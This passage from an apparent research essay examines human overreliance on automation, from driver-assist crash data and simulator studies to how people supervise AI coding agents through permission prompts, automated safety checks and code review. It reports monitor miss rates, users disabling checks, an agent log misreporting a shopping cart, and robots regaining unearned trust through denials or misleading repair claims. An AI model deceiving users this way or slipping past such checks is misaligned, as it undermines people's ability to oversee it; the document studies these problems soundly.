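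When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, most of the automation's apparent safety advantage disappeared. Drivers may also switch the automation off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. If they take over just before a crash, the result depends on whether the analyst counts the crash as automated or manual.

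It is fairer to compare similar cars with and without the system. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of this kind by Jessica Cicchino (2024), which covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. All the cars had crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, but only some also had Level 2 automation. After accounting for other differences, such as better headlights, the study found no reduction in crash rates from the automation. The NTSB takes this as a sign that Level 2 is a convenience rather than a safety feature.

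That is the best comparison available here, but it covers only two manufacturers and fairly old systems. Newer systems steer more reliably, which could prevent more crashes or encourage drivers to pay less attention. Some evidence supports the second effect. In another IIHS study, drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a later system that could steer for longer without a break than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer.

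Official crash reports can't settle the matter either, because a company that finds out about fewer crashes looks safer in them. Since 2021, carmakers have had to tell NHTSA about serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. But Teslas usually send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month.

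The reports also leave out how many miles people drove with each system, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them. Even with good records, if manual driving on the same roads caused one death per 100 million miles, a Level 2 system would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that it had a lower death rate.

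## Methods for calibrating trust, and what they achieve

Cameras and attention reminders can keep a driver's eyes on the road without changing what the driver expects the car to do. Other remedies try to change that expectation, or to make people check even when they expect no trouble. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly divides remedies for overreliance on AI advice into those that show people how reliable the system is and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Ideally, a remedy would help people catch more of a machine's failures without making them reject more of its good work, but many experiments instead measure how much trust people report.

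### Showing the machine's uncertainty

Showing drivers how uncertain the automation is gives them a reason to look up before anything goes wrong. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with a dashboard display that showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, reports that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than other drivers but still took over faster. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a single symbol for uncertainty. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision than drivers without it.

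Kunze and colleagues then tested a more finely graded display on 34 people. A simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they did a search task on a tablet. For half of them, the dashboard also showed a pulsing heart, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog cut visibility from a kilometre to about 90 metres. In the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle.

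Drivers with the display were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision at the closest point, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it. They also swerved less sharply. They did not take over significantly faster (2.1 seconds against 2.4), so the display probably helped by giving them a better understanding of the traffic around them. They had answered more questions about the traffic correctly in a quiz halfway through the drive.

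The display took effort to use. Drivers who had it completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and they spent about 12% of the period before the takeover request looking at the heart. Several complained about having to keep checking it, and they might well stop after months without a failure.

A bigger problem is that the car must detect its own uncertainty before it can display it. Kunze and colleagues tied the displayed heart rate directly to the fog and made the car fail when the fog was thickest, so the display correctly showed high uncertainty when the car failed. The Ford in Philadelphia had no specific uncertainty to display until just before it hit the stationary car. Language models have a related weakness. They cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

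A machine's track record is easier to display than its confidence in each answer, but it may be less useful because it doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids for people making decisions with AI advice. When people could see the AI's confidence in each answer, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. When they saw a chart of its past performance, they still tended to follow its wrong answers.

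### Practising with failures

Telling operators that a machine can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training.

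In the test that followed, the aid worked for the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students whom the researchers had only warned, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The latter group also looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute instead of 14.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, because the warned group had learned from the first miss what the other group had learned in training. The training therefore helped only with the first failure, which matters most with very reliable machines.

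Learning that the aid could miss a fault also did not teach the students that it could misidentify one. When the aid announced a fault at the end of the test but gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. In a later experiment with 88 students and a similar simulator, 44 met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of them followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. A training programme would therefore have to include each important kind of failure, which is difficult if nobody has thought of them all.

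*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that, since even the students with failure training made mistakes, but they show that the right training can make mistakes much rarer. The 2008 experiment had only about ten people in each group and tested them straight after the training. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts through a year of faultless operation.

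Some employers avoid this problem by repeating the exercise. Airlines regularly put pilots through failures in a simulator, and at many airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether the screener reacts. With an artificial failure every few days, people who check find a failure more often, even if real failures remain extremely rare. The main drawbacks are the time people spend on false problems and the care needed to keep an artificial failure from causing a real accident.

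### A warning when people rely too much

A machine could also alert its users only when they seem to be relying on it too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or examined a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Participants who examined the photographs themselves were right more than 80% of the time in either weather.

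An on-screen indicator that always showed the drone's current reliability had little effect on its own. Participants who received no other warning inspected 15% of the checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that was not statistically significant.

For the other groups, the software assumed overtrust if a participant chose the drone when manual inspection would have been more accurate and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave a cue, the most effective of which was a text balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea." In that group, manual inspections rose from 17% in good weather to 63% in the storm. A red warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes had smaller effects, and only the text mentioned the choice that participants had to reconsider.

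In the storm, people who got the text were right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for those who got no cue. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, though the text group was significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones. The gain is about what one would expect. If people are right 88% of the time when they inspect by hand and the drone is right half the time, raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from 58% to 74%.

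The method assumes that the software can determine whether the person or the drone is currently better at the task. It could in this experiment because the researchers had set the drone's accuracy. If a real drone could detect that its inspections had become worthless, it could just stop doing them. The results also don't establish that people recalibrated their trust in the drone. The balloon appeared only when choosing the drone was a mistake, so people may just have obeyed the software, and they could come to rely on it too much as well.

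Someone may also choose the drone because it is faster or less work, even if they know it is less accurate. Okamura and Yamada suggest correcting for this by multiplying the person's manual accuracy by a factor that represents their willingness to do the job by hand. If someone who is 86% accurate has a factor of 0.7, the software would warn them only when the drone's accuracy fell below about 60%. That would prevent some annoying warnings, but a supervisor who is reluctant to check would also get fewer warnings when checking is important.

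### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people spot a machine's bad reasons, but a plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, 66% of the tutors' decisions and 76% of the public's were wrong too. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. Adding written reasons or highlighting the relevant text did not remove the problem, and when the AI gave written reasons alone, the tutors were no longer significantly better than the public.

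*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself. The cost-of-checking rule predicts this result. A line drawn through a maze lowers *c*, the cost of a check, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph of medical reasoning may take as long to verify as making a fresh diagnosis, and if readers don't verify it, it only makes the AI's answer more persuasive.

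An explanation can also give reasons why the machine's answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (*Adjust for Trust*, 2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI.

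Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% when it was higher. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore gave people reasons to doubt the AI when their trust was high, and reasons to accept its answer when their trust was low. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%.

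These figures come from favourable conditions. People rated their trust after every problem, so the software did not have to infer it. They also found out immediately whether the AI had been right, whereas a supervisor at work may wait weeks to find out, or never learn.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A more demanding approach is to make people commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such "cognitive forcing" to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

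People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can notice errors they might otherwise miss, because the two answers differ. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors choosing among four possible diagnoses for each patient were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI was right about 71% of the time. If their errors were independent, the doctor's first answer would differ from the AI's in 91% of the cases the AI got wrong. But the two would also disagree on about 45% of all patients, and the doctor would be right in only about half of those disagreements, so the doctor would know that somebody had made a mistake but not who. In practice, doctors and AI systems probably find some of the same cases difficult, so more of the AI's errors would go unnoticed.

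Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing in 2021 with 199 people online, who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used cognitive forcing designs, which required them to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than with explanations alone. However, they tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so an employer who chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

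Forcing methods don't always help. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The doctors who accepted 26% of the misdiagnoses had all given their own diagnosis first, so people can still abandon a correct answer when a machine they trust disagrees.

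Srinivasan and Thomason found that a forced pause also reduced overreliance, but it did not help people who trusted the AI too little. Both methods require a decision that can wait, and a driver three seconds from an obstacle has no time to form an independent opinion and compare it with the car's output.

### Trust ratings and caught failures

Changes in reported trust don't reliably show whether a method works. In Beller's study, drivers trusted the car more when it displayed its uncertainty, while in Helldin's they trusted it less, yet both groups handled the automation better than drivers without a display. Either change could be an improvement, depending on how much the drivers trusted the car to begin with.

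People can also keep checking an aid's work after their trust in it has recovered. In the experiment with 88 students, those who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start reported much less trust in the aid, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they went on checking 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure, a difference that the trust ratings alone would not have shown.

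Checking is also an imperfect measure. Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Like the drivers who hit the garbage bag, four of those five had looked without taking in what they saw, and they could not recall it correctly.

Failure training has the most direct evidence of helping people catch more failures. There is also some evidence that people catch more failures in one-off decisions when they decide before seeing the machine's advice. Uncertainty displays have improved takeovers, and cues have changed when people choose to rely on a machine. All of this evidence comes from simulators and online tasks, including the work with doctors, who diagnosed invented patients for a small payment. Airlines, airports and hospitals use methods similar to some of these every day, which shows only that they are practical.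 Driver attention reminders have had far more real-world use.

### Apologies, promises and denials

After a failure, a robot may need to regain the trust of a user who has become too wary of it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared four messages a robot could give people after an error. Online participants managed 60 simulated deliveries of medicine in a hospital. For each one, they either sent a robot on its own or steered it remotely, and then did a counting task. On its own, the robot succeeded 75% of the time.

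When the robot failed, it gave a short explanation ("I mixed up the room numbers"), a longer explanation with a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed somebody else. The researchers used the choices of 16 people to estimate how often high or low trust followed each message.

| Event | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
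| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial preserved trust best and the long explanation restored it best, but one successful delivery restored it about twice as often as any message. The differences between messages are uncertain because, even if participants had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The robot also never failed without giving a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than silence.

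### Estimating trust from behaviour

Mangalindan and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to infer people's trust from their choices. In the model, a person is in one of two hidden states, high or low trust, and can change state after each delivery. People always sent the robot on simple deliveries when their trust was high, and 51% of the time when it was low.

Suppose the software starts with the researchers' estimate of a 6% probability that a new user's trust is high. The user sends the robot on a simple delivery, which trusting people do about twice as often as wary ones, so the probability rises to 11%. The robot succeeds, and because success leads some wary people to trust it, the probability rises to 30%. A second delivery that goes the same way raises it to 57%. If the user then steers the robot on a simple delivery, the probability drops to zero because trusting people never do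 that in this model, although a real user might do it out of curiosity or boredom.

Such models can describe the average pattern well. In this experiment, the estimates tracked people's own trust ratings, at least when the researchers averaged both over three deliveries. But they had fitted the model to the same people, so this doesn't test how well it would predict other people's behaviour. Judging one person's trust at a particular moment is harder. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of detecting very high or low trust from people's interactions with the AI, and none was accurate enough. Robots that plan around their users' trust, like the table-clearing robot, depend on such estimates.

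Software cannot detect overtrust from even a perfect estimate of trust alone. It also needs a measure of the robot's reliability, which is often still unknown.

### Restoring trust the robot has not earned

In the hospital experiment, participants would have scored more points by never trusting the robot to deliver on its own. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so with a 75% success rate it earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points per delivery. Steering it by hand always earned 30. Over 60 deliveries, the robot would earn 750 points on its own and 1,800 if steered. It would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering.

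By that standard, every message that kept people sending the robot made them lose points. Some participants may have knowingly given up points to avoid the work of steering, which would not be overtrust. But people who got the long explanations were told that staff had fixed the fault or were fixing it, while the chance of success stayed at 75%. The message that restored the most trust therefore encouraged a false belief about *p*, the chance of failure.

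Apologies can have a similar effect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched or counted bricks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Questionnaire scores showed that people regained 44% of their lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from questions about how the robot interacted and communicated. People also rated the robot as somewhat more competent, although the apology gave them no evidence of its competence.

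Timing can make a robot's attempts to regain trust more dangerous, because misplaced trust does the most harm when people are deciding whether to follow the robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner found in a 2015 simulated emergency that apologies and promises worked when the robot offered them at that point, but not immediately after its mistake.

Aroyo and colleagues note that robots can deceive people intentionally or through a designer's negligence. They distinguish trust in a robot's information from trust in its physical abilities. A robot that apologizes or denies fault relies on people's trust in its information to repair their trust in its physical abilities. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that wrongly shift the blame, but a robot often can't determine whether it was at fault. A promise to do better may be just as misleading.

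Repairing a user's trust after a failure is sometimes right. If a robot has made 2,000 deliveries with 20 failures, one more failure is hardly any evidence that it has become worse, and a user who stops using it is probably making a mistake. An accurate message about the robot's record could correct that, as could a report that technicians had replaced a broken sensor and the robot had since passed 200 test runs.

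Researchers could test this by having a robot give the same message after a genuine repair and after no repair. If people went back to relying on the robot equally in both cases, the message would be restoring trust whether or not the robot had been fixed. Mangalindan and colleagues plan to use their model to manage people's trust in real time. If the software were designed only to keep trust high, it would choose denials for users who already trusted the robot and long explanations for those who didn't. In this hospital, both groups would have lost points by believing these messages.

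## What happens when people supervise AI agents

Companies that run coding agents can record what users approve, reject and interrupt across hundreds of thousands of working sessions, which is evidence that simulators and online experiments can't provide. These records rarely show whether the users' decisions were right. To find that out, researchers have to plant errors and see who notices them.

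### The supervisor's jobs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add refunds to a billing program. The agent may first propose a plan, which the developer can approve, change or reject. While it works, it may ask permission for individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. The developer can watch its progress and interrupt. At the end, the developer can review the changed files before they go into the product.

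Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee AI agents. Some did much of their supervising before the agent started, by listing things it must never delete and splitting large jobs into pieces they could test separately. One developer wrote the crucial part of the code by hand when the agent's plan kept misunderstanding what was needed.

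The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. If they noticed a problem midway, it was hard to correct. One found that redirecting the agent didn't work, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. By contrast, a driver who takes over an automated car can continue from where the car is.

The developers said they supervised agents mostly by reviewing the code afterwards, which was slow because they hadn't written it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. When an agent fixed one mistake, the developer had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

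To save time, they skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to accept the agent's work on the subjects they knew least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit".

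Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right for a prototype that nobody will depend on, and the developers did check such work less. One developer who wrote software for other teams still approved every line. But 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. At the time of the interviews, in the summer of 2025, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People may supervise an agent that runs for hours quite differently.

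### Approving plans and approving actions

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approved 97% of its requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The 97% approval rate for commands does not by itself show that people approve carelessly, because a perfect supervisor would approve just as many if 97 commands in 100 were harmless. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, and rejecting one can simply be a way to ask for changes. But people are probably also better at judging plans than commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts concern how the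 work is done, which users have mostly left to the agent.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt had contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. In 80 cases, some of them the same ones, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper covers only reported problems, so it can't show how often review works.

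Many users escape approval fatigue by removing the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

An agent could learn from a user's past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have approved out of fatigue. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people's scrutiny varied with time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Approvals that a developer gives in a hurry are therefore a poor guide to what the agent should be allowed to do later.

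Refusals are ambiguous too. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object only to that command, or may not want the folder emptied by any method. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how well people review single actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with an agent and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

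Of 1,053 testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

The decline fits the older finding that people check steady automation less over time. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, so some of the decline could reflect who was still answering prompts rather than fatigue.

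The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own code. The lunch guests in the Hertfordshire robot experiment were in a similar position when they poured orange juice into somebody else's plant. Developers whose own files were at risk would probably read more carefully, but nobody knows how much more. The figures also come from Anthropic's own study and support its own product change, since the company published them when it announced that it was making the automated check the default.

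Still, only a large bias could account for the gap between 14% and 89%. The results also suggest that a human reviewer would add little to the automated check. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5%. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, which raises the share stopped by less than one percentage point over the check alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people too.

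The rule for when a check is worth making helps explain why people stop reading prompts. Suppose one command in 2,000 would do $1,000 of damage, an average of 50 cents a command. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of these commands saves about 7 cents per prompt. If reading the prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time at $72 an hour, it costs 10 cents. If the reviewer caught 89%, the same five seconds would save about 45 cents. A developer who stops reading prompts may therefore be sensibly skipping a check that catches too little, even though the commands are still just as dangerous.

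### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check works. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. For most other actions, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews it again and writes out its reasoning. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, this second review reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

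That low rate of false alarms matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick filter alone missed 6.6%, but adding the second look raised the miss rate to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could easily be 10% or 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software correctly identified an action as risky but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person who remembers what they meant has an advantage over the software in judging what they authorised, if they read the prompt.

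The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. Human reviewers usually see those explanations and may find them convincing. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the check was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and its August announcement still recommended that users review changes to such systems themselves.

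When the software blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may not have paid attention for an hour. This is somewhat like a takeover request in a Level 3 car, except that the agent can wait for a response. This handover may now be the most important moment for human review, but the study of 1,053 testers did not cover it.

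### Plain language and everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three permission systems. The study had no company funding, and its 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

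| Permission system | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18 |
| Software approves some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10 |
| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People in Yan's study who had to approve each action did far better than Anthropic's testers. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, more than a third of the actions were overreaching, and participants made only 18 decisions. A dangerous command is much easier to miss when it is written in technical notation and appears once among dozens of harmless ones.

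The software in the second group sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so detection wasn't the problem, but the participants still approved 46% of them. Approval wasn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves, only 7 let the assistant post about the trip, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

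Participants who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 67% of the overreaching actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, though the study can't confirm this. Yan also assigned some members of this group without randomisation. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three systems, including the one that blocked least.

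### Code that passes its tests

Permission prompts concern actions that might do immediate damage. Reviewing finished work is a different task, because the work can be wrong even if the agent did nothing dangerous. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant had an agent write code for six short tasks, and the code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

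In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the checks.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the people supervising the agent did more than the required checks, such as running the code again or asking the agent to verify it. But often these extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from members' bills, and the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

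In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. So the most common failure came earlier, when participants didn't think of the right thing to test.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The 6 beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the 7 advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but it is plausible that knowing Python helps people find a Python error and that having used many agents does not.

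Performance also seemed to depend on the preceding task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success is enough to undo this.

This is weak evidence, partly because the 11 cases came from just six people. Participants who met the silent defect before the obvious failure in the same round resolved it 39% of the time. If the extra care had only worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance or differences between the tasks probably account for some of the drop.

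More encouragingly, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% after the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. They checked no more often than before, but more of their checks were relevant. Engineering students benefited similarly from practising with an aid that sometimes failed. The experiment had no group without feedback, though, so ordinary practice may explain part of the gain. The overall figure also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since 8% of participants resolved the hardest one and 75% resolved the easiest.

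Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues first had 12 employees of a technology company run three web tasks at once with an agent. Of the 31 attempts that reached a result, 16 reached a wrong one. In one attempt, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

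The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The test had too few people to rule out a small gain in accuracy. In an earlier test of other designs, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, much as the developers judged the code by the plan.

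### More freedom and more interruptions

In most of the experiments, people used an unfamiliar agent for about an hour. Over months of use, people change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

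Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. If reading every prompt catches as little as the tester study suggests, the later strategy would be a better way to supervise, because it leaves people more attention for the plan and the result.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it appears. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but a user who has turned off the prompts can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if both were equally watchful. Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice at the task led to about 5 actions and one from an expert led to about 12. If new and experienced users of the tool differed by that much, interrupting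 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and 9% would mean one per 133 for experienced users. Interruptions per turn can therefore rise while interruptions per action fall, though this is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the tool.

In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

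The records don't include what users believe or what is at risk, so they can't show whether experienced users overtrust the agent. Some people who switch off the prompts know the danger and accept it because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. They rely on the agent without overtrusting it, and their choice is sensible if the agent works on a copy of the files that they can restore. Someone who does the same while the agent has access to a company's only customer database is probably underestimating either how likely a mistake is or how much harm it would do.

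Interrupting an agent only works if someone is watching. The 17 developers rarely watched, and an agent can delete a folder before anyone can stop it. Also, users who reach 750 sessions are those whose agent has mostly worked, so they may always have been different from users who gave up. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in the ordinary work of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped in time.

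Anthropic's data suggest that people who know the subject are better at rescuing a session. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in a verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. But Anthropic had its model Claude rate both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and correcting the agent counted as a sign of expertise. Some of the association may therefore come from the rating method.

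### Which findings recur

The table compares the main findings about robots, automated cars and similar systems with what studies of agents have found so far.

| Finding with earlier machines | Evidence with AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| People with other work to do check steady automation less over time | Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 prompts | Probably, though the figures compare different people |
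| Looking does not guarantee a response | Programmers missed most silent defects despite extra checks | Yes, but for a different reason |
| People handle announced failures better than silent ones | Programmers readily found faults that made the checks fail | Yes |
| Confidence is a poor guide to who will intervene well | Programmers were highly confident in 34 of 43 misses | Yes |
| Experiencing failures improves later checking | Silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51% after feedback | Probably, but without a comparison group |
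| Drivers learn to satisfy a reminder without supervising | Users click through prompts or turn them off | Partly, since users can remove the check completely |
| Experienced operators intervene later and to better effect | Experienced users approve less and interrupt more | Unclear, because nobody measured the effect |
| People need several seconds to take over safely | An agent can wait for an answer | Only when it acts without asking |
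| Unused skills fade | Some users say so | Untested |

The second row needs more explanation. The Volvo drivers who hit a garbage bag saw it in time but expected the car to deal with it. Most of the programmers who missed a defect never saw it, because nothing they did revealed it. Correcting expectations might help the drivers, but a programmer also needs to know what to test. An agent's supervisor can also make the drivers' mistake, for example by noticing an odd command and assuming the agent has a reason for it, though none of these experiments isolated that.

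### Text, time, numbers and undo

A driver can see a stopped car directly, but someone supervising an agent mostly reads text, much of which the agent wrote. That text can be false, like the log with the extra item in the shopping cart. But people can also reread it later, give it to a colleague or run another program over it, and the automated check depends on this. In driving, a second reviewer can't review the last three seconds before a crash in time to prevent it.

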